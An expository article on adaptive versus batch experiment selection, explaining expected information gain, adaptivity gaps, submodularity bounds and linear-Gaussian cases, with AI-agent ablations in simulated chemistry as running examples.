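# Adaptive versus Batch Experiment Selection: Measuring What an AI Agent Gains by Responding to Results

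## What is compared when an agent must plan all its experiments in advance?

An investigator with a limited number of experiments can use the result of each one to choose the next, which statisticians call adaptive or sequential design. In batch design, also called static or fixed design, the investigator plans every experiment in advance and runs them all as planned. An AI agent, a program that takes actions and receives their results (today usually built around a large language model), can work either way. If an evaluator makes the same agent do both, on the same problem and with the same number of experiments, the difference in outcome measures what the agent gains by responding to results. Engineers call this kind of test an ablation, because it removes one part of a system and keeps the rest the same to see how much worse the system does.

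*Beyond Accuracy* (Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller, 2026) simulates 200 chemical reactions in which a catalyst turns a starting material, the substrate, into a product. Each reaction follows one of 20 known mechanisms. In some, the catalyst slowly loses activity. In others, it must first be activated, or two catalyst molecules must pair up. The agent has five experiments to identify the mechanism, and for each it sets the starting concentrations of substrate, product and catalyst. The simulator returns noisy measurements at six time points, and a fitting program then reports how well each of the 20 mechanisms explains all the data so far.

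In the sequential arm of an ablation, the agent sees those reports before it chooses again. In one reasoning record from the benchmark, for example, the agent had narrowed the candidates to a few mechanisms, including some with an activation step and one in which the catalyst needs a second substrate molecule to work. It proposed running the reaction with very little substrate, which should slow or stall the mechanism that needs a second substrate molecule but not those with an activation step.

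In the batch arm, the agent would get the same 20 candidates and five runs, but it would have to choose all five sets of concentrations before the first reaction starts. It could still include a low-substrate run, but it could not save that run for cases in which the substrate-hungry mechanism has not been ruled out. Kuroki and colleagues did not run this arm with their language models. Their non-adaptive comparison is a fixed plan, made without an agent, that spreads five points widely over the possible concentrations.

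Both arms should use the same final analysis to turn all the collected data into an answer. In this benchmark, the fitting program selects the mechanism that fits best, so an agent cannot make up for badly chosen experiments by interpreting the data cleverly.

### Experiments, beliefs and information

Besides laboratory work, the experiments in *Optimal experimental design* (Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk, 2024) include running an expensive simulation, arranging a network of sensors and planning the path of an aircraft that carries instruments. Each has settings x that the experimenter controls and an outcome y that nobody can predict with certainty. The outcome depends on an unknown θ, such as the identity of the mechanism.

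Before the experiment, the investigator's beliefs about θ form a probability distribution, the prior p(θ). Afterwards they form the posterior, which follows from Bayes' rule:

p(θ | x, y) = p(y | θ, x) · p(θ) / p(y | x)

Each hypothesis gains or loses probability according to how well it predicted the result. The posterior then becomes the prior for the next experiment.

Uncertainty is usually measured by entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where the sum runs over the hypotheses and the unit is the bit. Entropy is zero when one hypothesis is certain, 1 bit for two equally likely hypotheses, and about 4.32 bits for 20. The drop in entropy from prior to posterior, called the information gain, measures how much an experiment taught. The idea goes back to *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956), in which Lindley adapted it from Claude Shannon's theory of communication for experiments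 that aim to gain knowledge rather than to reach a decision.

Since the outcome is unknown when the choice has to be made, the investigator averages over the outcomes that the current beliefs predict. The result is the expected information gain:

EIG(x) = H[p(θ)] − Σ p(y | x) · H[p(θ | x, y)]

The sum runs over the possible outcomes y. A single surprising result can leave an investigator less certain than before, but the average reduction in uncertainty over all outcomes is never negative.

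Suppose a catalyst is equally likely to decay or not decay during a reaction, so the entropy is 1 bit. A long run stalls 80% of the time if the catalyst decays, and never if it does not. The chance of a stall is then 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. A stall shows that the catalyst decays, which reduces the entropy to zero, a gain of 1 bit. If there is no stall, which has probability 0.6, the probability of decay falls to one in six and the entropy falls to 0.65 bits, a gain of 0.35 bits. The expected information gain is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.61 bits.

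A second long run adds no information after a stall, but after a run without a stall it adds another 0.45 bits on average, if each run with a decaying catalyst has an independent chance of stalling. The advantage of adapting comes entirely from this dependence of the second experiment's value on the first result. An agent that has seen a stall can use its second run to investigate another question, perhaps whether the catalyst decays on its own or only while it is bound to the substrate. An agent that committed to two long runs in advance can't make that change.

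### A batch plan as a policy that ignores its inputs

However an agent makes up its mind, its choices amount to a rule that takes in what has happened so far and returns the next experiment. Foster, Ivanova and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Adaptive Design*, call this rule a policy and write it as a function π of the history:

xₜ = π(x₁, y₁, …, xₜ₋₁, yₜ₋₁)

A batch plan is the special case of this definition in which the function returns the same x₁, the same x₂ and so on, whatever the outcomes were. Shen and Huan (2021) point out in *Bayesian Sequential Optimal Experimental Design for Nonlinear Models* that a search for the best policy includes every batch plan, so the best adaptive policy has an expected value at least as high as that of the best batch plan. At the same budget, the ratio between these two values is the adaptivity gap, and their difference, in bits or in correct answers, is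 the adaptivity gain.

Shen and Huan also implement the definition as an ablation. Their policy is a neural network whose inputs are the number of the current experiment and the record of earlier settings and outcomes. For the batch version, they remove the record, keep the number, and train the network as before. Because the experiment number is the only remaining input, the network's choice of setting cannot depend on earlier outcomes.

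The guarantee holds on average and only for the best policy of each kind. A common shortcut is the greedy policy, which picks the experiment with the highest expected information gain at each step, then updates its beliefs before choosing the next. As Huan and colleagues describe the trade-off, a greedy policy uses feedback but does not look ahead to later experiments, while a batch plan coordinates all its experiments but gets no feedback. Neither is guaranteed to beat the other, and there is no guarantee for a language-model agent, which may be poor at both using feedback and coordinating experiments. Many practical designs are partly adaptive, with the agent choosing experiments in groups, or rounds, and seeing results only when a round is complete.

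### Adaptive choice, adaptive stopping and passive data

An agent can use results to decide what to try next and whether to continue. *Sequentiality and Adaptivity Gains in Active Hypothesis Testing* (Naghshvar and Javidi, 2012) separates these decisions and identifies four classes of policy, in which results inform the choice of experiment, the stopping point, both or neither. The paper calls a policy "sequential" if it uses results to decide when to stop, and "adaptive" if it uses them to decide what to observe. But the sequential arm of the ablation discussed here is sequential in the more common sense that it chooses each experiment after seeing the last result.

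The decaying catalyst shows that an agent can save runs by deciding when to stop, even when it has no choice of experiment. If the long run is the only experiment on offer, an agent that may stop after a stall needs 1.6 runs on average, while a fixed plan uses two, and both end with exactly the same beliefs. If only the sequential arm could stop early, an evaluator might attribute this kind of reduction in runs to better choice of experiments. Shen and Huan avoid this problem by fixing the number of runs in both arms.

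Adaptive-versus-batch comparisons are more often confused with studies that compare an active agent with a passive one. The ablation in *VISTA* (2026) tests an agent that repairs the software of a second agent, which performs robot tasks. The full version can open a live scene and probe it, while the passive version has to diagnose failures from recorded runs. After one round of repairs, the success rate had risen by 50.0 percentage points with live probing and by 39.1 without it. After two rounds, it had risen by 85.9 and 56.3 points. Those differences are large, but the passive version lost both the ability to choose its data and the ability to base those choices on earlier results, so the ablation doesn't show how much each loss contributed.

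*Actively Obtaining Environmental Feedback for Autonomous Action Evaluation Without Predefined Measurements* (2026) also compares an agent that switches factors on and off based on what it has observed with one that watches them change at random. A batch arm would fall between these conditions. The agent would still choose which factors to switch, and in what order, but it would make all of these choices before seeing any results. The difference in performance between the random condition and the batch arm would measure the benefit of choosing experiments, and the difference between the batch arm and the active agent would measure the benefit of adapting them to results.

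An ideal reasoner learns the same amount from a piece of evidence whoever produced it, but a real learner may not. In *Do it yourself* (Brod, Holstein and colleagues, 2025), 95 children aged five to seven learned what makes an object displace water. All of them saw experiments that the researchers had fixed in advance. Some predicted each outcome themselves, while others watched the predictions of a made-up child, which a model had matched to the watching child's own starting beliefs. On a later test with new tasks, the children who had made their own predictions scored 75%, against 67% for the others. The effect is modest (one-tailed p = 0.040) and provides little direct evidence about software. Still, it is a reason not to build the non-adaptive arm by giving an agent somebody else's data, because any deficit might then arise from the data not being the agent's own.

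### Why the comparison suits simulated worlds

In a simulated world, the evaluator knows the true mechanism and the agent does not, so the evaluator can mark the agent's answer right or wrong. In a real laboratory, nobody may know the right answer. The evaluator can also reset the simulated world and run it again under the other arm, and the agent can start afresh if it keeps no memory between runs. A human chemist who had worked through the sequential arm would start the batch arm already knowing the answer.

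*CrashGym* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses these properties in a simulated market that is about to crash. An agent must pick one of two rescue measures, and in some conditions it may first try them out on a laboratory copy of the market. The simulator then carries out both measures on a separate copy, so the loss from a wrong choice is known exactly. For the one model with a complete record, access to the laboratory cut the average loss, relative to the better measure, from 8.878 to 3.785 units over 24 markets. This is again a different ablation, since it compares experiments with no experiments, but one detail of the simulator's design is also useful for comparing adaptive and batch selection. Each random number depends on the seed, the step and the participant that needs it, and not on what happened earlier. Two arms with the same seed therefore meet identical chance events even after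 they have taken different actions. With an ordinary stream of random numbers, the chance events could differ as soon as the arms ran different experiments.

Simulation also lets the evaluator estimate what a near-ideal policy would achieve, because the evaluator knows the distribution from which the simulator drew the truth. Such estimates are less reliable outside a simulation. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023) warn in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* that when the model of the experiment is wrong, adaptive methods can get stuck choosing nearly the same measurement repeatedly. However, simulation limits what the evaluation covers. The agents of Kuroki and colleagues choose from a fixed list that always contains the true mechanism, so they never need to think of a hypothesis that is missing from it.

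### Three questions the comparison can answer

The same two arms can serve different purposes, and it helps to choose one before running them. An evaluator may want to know how much adapting helps in a given world, which depends on the world and the budget. The evaluator can measure this without a language model by comparing the best adaptive policy with the best batch plan, or the closest approximations an algorithm can compute.

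Whether a particular agent obtains that gain is a separate question, and answering it requires running the same agent in both arms. Suppose the best adaptive policy gains 0.8 bits over the best batch plan, while an agent's two arms differ by 0.1 bits. The agent has missed most of the available gain. If the best adaptive policy also gained only 0.1 bits, the agent's difference would match the available gain. The agent's two scores are therefore hard to interpret without an estimate of how much adaptivity could gain in that world.

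The remaining question is whether sequential experiments justify the extra time they take. *Optimal Experimental Design Using A Consistent Bayesian Approach* (2017) points out that batch design is often necessary when one experiment cannot wait for the results of another. Choosing the next experiment also takes time. Foster and colleagues give the example of a survey that adapts to each respondent, who will not sit through a long computation between questions. An ablation with equal numbers of experiments ignores this time, much as Lu and colleagues leave the costs of experimenting out of their measure of its value. If a reaction takes a day and the laboratory has five vessels, five sequential experiments take five days and a batch of five takes one. In five days, the laboratory could run 25 experiments planned in advance. If time is scarcer than materials, it is fairer to compare the five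 sequential experiments with those 25.

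## How much can adapting to results be worth?

For a given number of experiments, let V_A be the highest score that any adaptive policy earns on average, over all the possible truths and outcomes, and let V_B be the highest average score of any batch plan. The gap and the gain defined earlier are then:

adaptivity gap = V_A / V_B

adaptivity gain = V_A − V_B

If the score is a quantity to minimize, such as the number of experiments needed to reach a certain answer, the gap is V_B / V_A. Theorists often use the term for a whole class of problems. *Maximizing Stochastic Monotone Submodular Functions* (Asadpour and Nazerzadeh, 2009) defines the gap as the largest ratio for any problem in the class. An upper bound on the gap therefore applies to every problem in the class, while a lower bound shows only that some problem reaches it.

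Since the policies include every batch plan, the gap is never below 1. To see when it is larger, take two experiments and fix the first, x₁. Let Q(y₁, x₂) be the average final score if the first outcome is y₁ and the second experiment is x₂. A batch investigator chooses one x₂ for all outcomes, and an adaptive investigator chooses x₂ after seeing y₁. Their best average scores satisfy

average over y₁ of [ max over x₂ of Q(y₁, x₂) ] ≥ max over x₂ of [ average over y₁ of Q(y₁, x₂) ]

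because, for each outcome, the best x₂ for that outcome scores at least as well as any x₂ chosen for all of them. The inequality holds for every x₁, including the one in the best batch plan. With more experiments, the same step applies repeatedly, working backwards from the last choice. The two sides are equal only if a single x₂ is best after every possible outcome, so adapting has value only when some result would change what to do next.

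### Sixteen positions and four questions

An object is equally likely to be in any of 16 positions in a row, so its position has 4 bits of entropy. An investigator may ask four questions of the form "is it above x?" and always gets a correct answer.

The adaptive investigator asks whether the object is above 8, then whether it is above 12 (if yes) or above 4 (if no), and so on. Each answer halves the number of candidates, from 16 to 8, 4, 2 and 1. The investigator therefore always finds the object after four questions and gains all 4 bits.

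A batch investigator chooses four values of x in advance, which cut the row into five intervals. The answers show which interval contains the object but not where in the interval it is. The investigator can name one position per interval, so the final guess is right for five of the 16 positions, or 31% of the time, wherever the cuts fall. The information gained does depend on the cuts. It is highest when the intervals are as equal as possible, with four of length 3 and one of length 4:

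4 × (3/16) × log₂(16/3) + (4/16) × log₂(16/4) = 1.81 + 0.50 = 2.31 bits

To find the object every time, a batch investigator needs 16 intervals and therefore 15 cuts, which means asking every question on the menu.

| Score | Adaptive | Batch | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of naming the position | 100% | 31% | 3.2 |
| Information gained | 4 bits | 2.31 bits | 1.73 |
| Average share of positions ruled out | 94% | 80% | 1.18 |
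| Questions needed for certainty | 4 | 15 | 3.75 |

The gap ranges from 1.18 to 3.75 across the rows, even though the object, questions and strategies are the same, so a reported gap means little unless the metric is also given.

The menu of experiments matters just as much. Suppose the investigator may ask whether the object is in any chosen set of positions. Four questions fixed in advance are now enough:

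- Is it in 9–16?
- Is it in 5–8 or 13–16?
- Is it in 3–4, 7–8, 11–12 or 15–16?
- Is it in an even position?

Each of the 16 positions gives a different combination of answers, so the batch investigator also finds the object every time and the gap is 1 on every metric. A question about a set can divide both the lower and upper halves at once, but a second "above x" question can divide only one of them, so the investigator needs the first answer to know which half to divide.

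On the restricted menu, the gap has no upper limit. With 2ᵏ positions and k questions, halving always gains k bits. A batch of k cuts has only k + 1 possible results, so it gains at most log₂(k + 1) bits. For 1,024 positions and ten questions, halving gains 10 bits and always identifies the right position, while a batch gains at most 3.46 bits and identifies the right position with a probability of 1.1%.

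*Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) uses the same kind of problem to prove a lower bound on the ratio between the number of questions needed in a fixed order and the number needed adaptively. There are n possible questions and n + 1 possible thresholds, and the investigator must continue until the threshold is certain. This requires asking about the positions on either side of the threshold. After n/4 questions in a fixed order, the chance of having asked about even one of them is at most one half, so the average number of questions is at least n/8. Halving needs about log₂ n. With 1,000 possible questions, a fixed order needs at least 125 on average, and halving needs at most 10. The ratio grows at least in proportion to n/log n for large n. The bound holds even if the investigator with the fixed order may stop as soon as the threshold is certain, so the advantage comes from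 choosing better questions and not from stopping earlier.

The gap between adaptive and batch selection can remain when the menu of questions is slightly richer. *Order-Optimal Sequential 1-Bit Mean Estimation in General Tail Regimes* (2026) proves this for an investigator who estimates the mean of a random quantity X from questions of the form "is X in [a, b]?", each about a new draw of X. The proof places pairs of similar distributions at different points along a line. Each question can help distinguish the two distributions in at most two pairs. A batch investigator therefore has to spread questions over all the pairs, while an adaptive investigator can first find the right region and then ask only about it.

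### Diminishing returns and independent outcomes

Under some conditions, the gap between adaptive and batch selection is never large. The best-known condition is diminishing returns: adding an experiment to a small set helps at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one. Mathematicians call a score with this property submodular. Golovin and Krause give the example of sensors that monitor an area. Another sensor helps less when there are already many, because their ranges overlap.

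Asadpour and Nazerzadeh prove that the gap is at most e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, under three conditions: the score is submodular, more experiments never lower it, and the outcomes of different experiments are independent. The best batch plan then scores at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best adaptive policy scores. *Discrete Stochastic Submodular Maximization* (2015) notes that the proof relies on a stronger version of the second condition than usual.

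The bound is tight, as a simple example shows. Suppose ten sites each need a working sensor, and an investigator has 100 sensors that each work with probability 1/10. The best batch plan puts ten at each site. Each site then has a working sensor with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%, so the plan covers 6.5 sites on average. An adaptive investigator adds sensors to one site until one works, then moves to the next, and covers 8.8 sites on average. The gap is therefore 8.8/6.5 = 1.35. With m sites, m² sensors and a success probability of 1/m, the share of sites covered approaches 63% for the batch plan and 100% for the adaptive policy as m grows, so the gap approaches 1.58.

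The proof of the upper bound turns the best adaptive policy into a batch plan. Let yᵢ be the probability that the adaptive policy runs experiment i. A batch investigator can include experiment i at random with probability yᵢ, without knowing in advance when it will be worthwhile. Because outcomes are independent, experiment i is as likely to succeed in the batch as when the adaptive policy chooses it in response to earlier results.

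We now add experiments to the batch at random over one unit of time, each at rate yᵢ. Because returns diminish, the expected score always rises at a rate at least equal to its remaining shortfall from the adaptive score. By the end, the shortfall is at most 1/e of its original size, so the batch's expected score is at least 1 − 1/e of the adaptive score. Finally, we replace the random batch with a fixed list that does at least as well.

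Asadpour and Nazerzadeh prove the same 63% guarantee for the greedy policy when the only constraint is the number of experiments.

The independence condition is the hardest to meet in an investigation of an unknown system. All the experiments on a catalyst depend on the same mechanism, so the result of one changes the odds for the others. Without this dependence, they could not provide evidence about a common cause. Asadpour and Nazerzadeh show how much the condition matters with an example, paraphrased here. One of n boxes contains a prize, a note gives the number of that box, and the investigator may inspect two items, counting the note as one. An adaptive investigator reads the note and opens the right box. A batch investigator does best by opening two boxes, which finds the prize with probability 2/n. The gap is n/2, or 50 with 100 boxes, even though the score is simply the value of what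 the investigator finds.

Golovin and Krause extended diminishing returns to problems with dependent outcomes. A score is adaptive submodular if the expected benefit of an experiment never rises as results come in. This condition preserves the greedy policy's 63% guarantee, but it does not keep the gap between adaptive and batch selection small. Their threshold problem meets the condition when the score is the probability of the hypotheses ruled out, but a batch needs on the order of n/log n times as many experiments as an adaptive policy.

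They had no such example for the highest score within a fixed number of experiments, but *Adaptivity in Adaptive Submodularity* (Esfandiari, Karbasi and Mirrokni, 2019) provides one. Suppose ten bags contain 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 items. An investigator who doesn't know which item belongs to which bag picks ten items and scores a point for each different bag. Each pick also reveals everything else in the same bag. An adaptive investigator avoids the bags already found and scores 10. A batch investigator can only pick at random and scores about 3.7 on average, because half the items belong to the largest bag. More generally, picking r items at a time reduces the score to at most order (log r)²/r of the sequential optimum. Results are useful in this problem because they show which other experiments would be redundant.

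Fujii and Sakaue (2019), in *Beyond Adaptive Submodularity*, give an upper bound for problems that only partly satisfy these conditions. They define the gap as batch value divided by adaptive value, the inverse of the ratio used here. In the present terms, their theorem is:

adaptivity gap ≤ 1 / (β · γ)

Both β and γ are at most 1. The adaptive submodularity ratio γ measures how far a policy's value can exceed the sum of its experiments' separate values, where each value is estimated before any results and weighted by the chance that the policy runs that experiment. It equals 1 if the score is adaptive submodular. The supermodularity ratio β measures redundancy within a batch. It is the smallest ratio of a set's value to the sum of its members' separate values.

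The value of the best adaptive policy is at most 1/γ times the weighted sum of the experiments' separate values. With a budget of k experiments, that sum cannot exceed the total for the k experiments with the highest separate values. Running those k as a batch yields at least β times their total, which proves the bound.

The 16-position example shows what a low β means. Considered separately, the four best questions are "above 7?", "above 8?", "above 9?" and "above 10?". Their separate values add up to 3.93 bits, but together they yield only 1.80 bits because they divide the row in nearly the same place. Some problems have enough structure to keep both ratios high. In one standard model of how advertisements influence customers, Fujii and Sakaue's theorem limits the gap for choosing k advertisements to 2k/(k + 1), which is always below 2.

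### Results that lead to the next experiment

The gap can be especially large when the investigator needs each result to decide where to look next. *Efficient nonmyopic active search with applications in drug and materials discovery* (Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues, 2018) studies active search, in which an investigator has T tests to find as many members of a rare class as possible, such as useful compounds in a large library. It compares testing one compound at a time with testing b at a time. In the second version, the investigator still sees results after every round of b tests, so it is not a full batch plan.

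They prove that in some problems the best one-at-a-time policy finds at least order b/log T times as many targets as the best policy with rounds of b tests. In their construction, a binary tree encodes the location of a large group of targets, and each node on the correct path has a label showing whether to go left or right next. An investigator who tests one node at a time can follow the path down one level per test. An investigator who must choose b tests at once doesn't know which way the path will turn, and so has to use many of them on branches off the path. To be sure of following the path through four levels in one round, the investigator must test all 15 nodes in those levels.

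The 15 questions about the 16 positions form a tree of the same kind, with "above 8?" at the top and "above 4?" and "above 12?" on the next level. However, the only task there is to find the object. In active search, an investigator who reaches the end of the path early can use the remaining tests to collect targets, while one who is still working out the path collects almost none.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that the theorem can inform the choice of batch size in drug discovery, where screening equipment can process 96 or more compounds at a time. The theorem does not give the loss for a plate of 96, because its bound leaves out a constant factor and describes a problem designed to make batches perform badly. Jiang and colleagues also prove that no policy can guarantee a constant fraction of the optimal policy's finds if its computing time is practical, meaning that it grows only as a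 power of the problem's size. Part of a large theoretical gain from adapting may therefore be unattainable for any real agent.

### When the advantage is in stopping or moving on

If experiments have a cost and the adaptive investigator may stop early, the gap can be large even when all the experiments are identical. *Pandora's Knapsack via Simple Policies* (2025) considers n identical boxes. Each costs 1 to open and contains a prize of n + 1 with probability 1/n, and the investigator needs only one prize. With 100 boxes, the best batch plan opens a single box and earns 0.01 on average, while opening boxes until a prize appears earns an average of 0.63. The gap is therefore a factor of about 63, and it grows in proportion to n. It comes entirely from knowing when to stop, since the boxes are all the same. The 1.58 bound does not apply, even though the boxes are independent, because opening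 another box can lower the score.

*Batched Pandora's Box* (2026) lets both investigators stop early and reaches a very different result. Both open boxes in groups, but one chooses each group after seeing earlier contents, while the other must fix a menu of groups in advance. The paper proves that the adaptive investigator can do better by at most a constant factor. In an example with three boxes, the adaptive policy opens one box, stops if it contains 9, and opens the other two together if it contains nothing. It earns 2.28 on average, about 2% more than the 2.232 earned by the best fixed menu. With adjusted numbers, the adaptive policy earns 1.193 times as much as the best fixed menu.

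An investigator can also use results to decide when to move from one option to the next, which allows more adaptation than deciding only when to stop, but less than choosing each trial freely. Guha and Munagala (2008), in *Sequential Design of Experiments via Linear Programming*, consider an investigator who tests several independent options, such as medical treatments, within a budget and then selects one. The best batch plan is within a constant factor of the best adaptive policy if a single trial reveals everything about an option. But when each trial reveals only a little, even the best batch plan can do much worse than the adaptive policy, because the investigator cannot take trials away from a treatment that has started to look poor.

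Even limited use of feedback avoids most of that loss. Guha and Munagala construct policies that test the options in a fixed order, use results to determine how long to test each one, and never return to an earlier option. These policies earn at least a quarter of what the best fully adaptive policy earns.

### Gains that grow with the penalty for error

Naghshvar and Javidi consider an investigator who must decide which of several hypotheses is true. A wrong answer carries the same penalty as L samples, so the average penalty is the average number of samples plus L times the probability of error. They calculate the adaptivity gain as the difference in average penalty between an investigator who can use results to choose the next test and one who cannot. Both can stop when the evidence is strong enough.

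The analysis assumes that every pair of hypotheses has some test that can tell them apart, and that no single sample can rule out a hypothesis with certainty. The noise-free questions about the 16 positions violate the second assumption.

Let D(i, j, a) be the average evidence that one sample from test a provides for hypothesis i over hypothesis j when i is true. Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the investigator divides samples among the tests in proportions λ, evidence for i over its closest rival accumulates at the rate

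R(i, λ) = min over j ≠ i of Σₐ λₐ · D(i, j, a)

An investigator who cannot adapt has to choose one set of proportions for all the hypotheses. An adaptive investigator can first find out which hypothesis is probably true, then switch to the tests that confirm it fastest. Let r_shared be the best average rate with one set of proportions and r_own the average rate when each hypothesis has its own best set, using the harmonic mean in both cases. If all the hypotheses are equally likely at the start, then for large L:

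adaptivity gain ≈ log L × (1/r_shared − 1/r_own)

The gain grows in proportion to log L unless the same proportions of tests are best for every hypothesis. With only two hypotheses, it grows if a different test best confirms each one. Naghshvar and Javidi give an example with two tests and normally distributed noise, where the rates are 2.27 without adaptation and 2.98 with it. For large L, the investigator who can't adapt needs about 31% more tests. As L increases, the ratio between the two investigators' test counts (the gap) stays close to 1.31, while the difference (the gain) grows without limit.

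### Why information gain escapes the constant bounds

The gap in expected information gain has no general constant bound, because for the "above x" questions the ratio of k to log₂(k + 1) grows without limit.

They also show that two conditions fail. The answers are not independent, because they all depend on the object's position, and a question's value does not always fall as results come in. At the start, "above 4?" is worth 0.81 bits. It becomes worth 1 bit if the investigator learns that the object is not above 8, and nothing if the object is above 8. The average over the two answers is 0.5 bits, which is lower than 0.81, so returns diminish for someone who plans in advance. But an adaptive investigator asks the question only when it is worth 1 bit. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (2021) makes the same point about systems that learn people's preferences by asking them questions.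 Choosing the most informative question at each step has a constant-factor guarantee when the investigator selects all the questions before seeing any answers, but not once answers start to arrive.

Returns can even increase within a batch. Suppose two catalysts each have one of two mechanisms, with equal probability and independently, and the investigator wants to know only whether the mechanisms are the same. Identifying one catalyst's mechanism yields no information about this, while identifying both yields 1 bit. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) shows by counterexample that information gain is not submodular in general, but proves that it is under certain conditional independence assumptions. For experiments, the main requirement is that the outcomes be independent given the unknown quantities. This usually holds if each run has its own noise and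 the unknown quantities include everything the runs share. It can fail when the investigator cares about only some of the unknown quantities, as in *Deep Adaptive Model-Based Design of Experiments* (2026), which counts only information about chosen target parameters.

If a condition fails, the guarantee no longer holds, but the gap can still be small. In the two-catalyst example, a batch plan that tests both catalysts gains the full bit, and no adaptive policy with two tests can gain more.

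In a screening experiment, the investigator varies many factors to find the few that affect the outcome. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026) splits the total information gained into two parts: information about which factors are active, and information about the sizes of their effects once the active set is known. With a known active set, a linear model and normally distributed noise of known variance, the uncertainty about effect sizes depends on which runs the investigator makes and not on their results. The paper concludes that a fixed design can gain as much information about effect sizes as any adaptive policy, and that the whole advantage of adapting comes from finding the active set.

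When the investigator studies only the separate effect of each factor and has at least as many runs as factors, a fixed design can tell all the factors apart, so adapting has no advantage. With fewer runs, early results can identify likely candidates and later runs can concentrate on them. In that case, the two parts may be harder to separate than the paper suggests, because its argument about effect sizes assumes that the active set is known. A batch investigator with too few runs must choose a design that suits every plausible set, while an adaptive investigator who has found the active factors can also measure their effects more precisely.

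## When do one or two looks at the results, or none, do as well?

In a linear model with normally distributed noise, a fixed design can measure effect sizes as precisely as any adaptive policy once the active factors are known.

### Why results don't reduce uncertainty in a linear model

Suppose that each experiment returns

y = θd + ε

where θ is the unknown quantity, d is a setting that the investigator controls and ε is normally distributed noise with variance 1. The prior for θ is also normal, with variance 9. Shen and Huan use this problem to test their algorithm, with two experiments and settings between 0.1 and 3. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is normal, and its variance σ² satisfies

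1/σ² = 1/9 + d₁² + d₂²

The outcomes y₁ and y₂ do not appear. They determine the centre of the posterior, while the settings alone determine its width. Since the entropy of a normal distribution depends only on its width, the information gained is

½ log₂(9/σ²) = ½ log₂(1 + 9(d₁² + d₂²))

Two experiments at the highest setting, d = 3, therefore yield 3.67 bits whatever they return.

The same is true with many unknowns. In simplified notation, the formula in *Risk-Aware Goal-Oriented Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design* (2026) for the posterior covariance, which describes the remaining uncertainty about all the unknowns together, is

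Σ_post = (Σ⁻¹ + AᵀΓ⁻¹A)⁻¹

Here Σ is the prior covariance, Γ is the noise covariance, and each row of A shows how the expected outcome of one experiment depends on the unknowns. The data do not appear in this formula either.

An adaptive policy can still run different experiments after different outcomes, but whichever list it ends up running leaves the same uncertainty as if the investigator had planned that list in advance. The policy's expected information gain is therefore an average over lists, which can't exceed the gain from the best list. This makes the adaptivity gap exactly 1, and the same argument applies to any score that depends only on the posterior covariance.

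To make their test harder, Shen and Huan subtract a penalty that depends on the final variance. The highest possible average score is then 0.783, and their trained adaptive policy averaged 0.775 over 10,000 simulated runs. A batch plan that sets d to about 0.48 in both experiments reaches the maximum of 0.783.

Results don't help in deciding when to stop, either. *Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design* (2025) considers a similar linear problem in which the investigator may end the experiments early. The best stopping rule is to run a fixed number of experiments.

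"Linear" here means linear in the unknowns, so the model may describe a curve. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) shows that the best designs for fitting a polynomial do not depend on the values observed so far, even if the polynomial is the wrong model. An agent that assumes a linear model could therefore choose the same experiments in both arms of an ablation, even in a world where an agent with a better model would gain by adapting.

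When the unknown enters the model nonlinearly, the best experiment usually depends on the unknown's value. Suppose a catalyst's activity at time t is e^(−θt), and the investigator wants to estimate the decay rate θ. A measurement is most sensitive to θ at t = 1/θ, because little has decayed much earlier and little activity is left much later. A measurement at four times the best time provides only about 4% as much Fisher information, a measure of how precisely data can determine an unknown. The investigator therefore needs a rough idea of θ to choose a good time, and an early result can provide it. Rainforth and colleagues note that statisticians first used Fisher information to choose designs for linear models with normal noise, where it does not depend on the unknown.

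### The same model with a different goal

Even in a linear model, adapting can help an investigator who wants to find the best option. Suppose three catalysts have unknown yields, each with an independent normal prior of mean 0 and variance 1. A run measures one catalyst's yield with noise of variance 1. The investigator has four runs and then chooses a catalyst.

The best batch plan tests each catalyst once and repeats one of them. This provides 1.79 bits of information about the yields, and the selected catalyst has an average true yield of 0.630. An adaptive investigator can test each catalyst once and then repeat one of the two leaders. This also provides 1.79 bits, but the selected catalyst's average true yield rises to 0.642. The difference is small because only the last run depends on earlier results, but that run raises the average yield by about a third more than the repeat in the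 batch plan does.

Suppose, for example, that the estimates after three runs are 0.9, 0.8 and −1.0. A fourth run provides the same 0.29 bits whichever catalyst the investigator tests. Testing either of the two leaders increases the expected yield of the final choice by 0.12. Testing the third catalyst would have to raise its estimate by 1.9, more than four standard deviations, to change the choice.

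Azizi, Kveton and Ghavamzadeh (2021), in *Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification in Structured Bandits*, develop this idea for larger problems. Their algorithm splits the budget evenly over several stages and removes a fixed share of the options after each one. If it removes half each time, it narrows 64 options to one in six stages. Within a stage, the allocation of runs depends on which options remain and not on the latest measurements. Azizi and colleagues prove that, with a suitable allocation, the probability of choosing the wrong option in a linear model is at most

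2η log K · exp(−BΔ² / (4σ²d log K))

Here K is the number of options, B the budget, Δ the difference between the best two options, σ² the noise variance and d the number of features that describe each option. The algorithm keeps one in η options at each stage, and the logarithms have base η. The bound falls exponentially with the budget and depends on the number of options only through log K. The algorithm is an adaptive method that needs only a few looks at the results, but the bound does not measure how much worse a batch plan would do.

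### An experiment that can replace all the others

Adapting also has no value if one experiment is at least as informative as every other, whatever the truth. A laboratory may have two sensors that measure the same quantity, one of them noisier. Anyone with a reading from the better sensor can produce an equivalent of the worse reading by adding random noise. Naghshvar and Javidi state the condition for a menu of any size. An experiment a* dominates if, for every other experiment a, some random transformation W turns outcomes of a* into outcomes with the same distribution as those of a:

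qᵢᵃ(z) = ∫ qᵢᵃ*(y) W(y; z) dy  for every hypothesis i

Here qᵢᵃ is the distribution of outcomes of experiment a if hypothesis i is true. W must be the same for every hypothesis so that an investigator can apply it without knowing which one is true.

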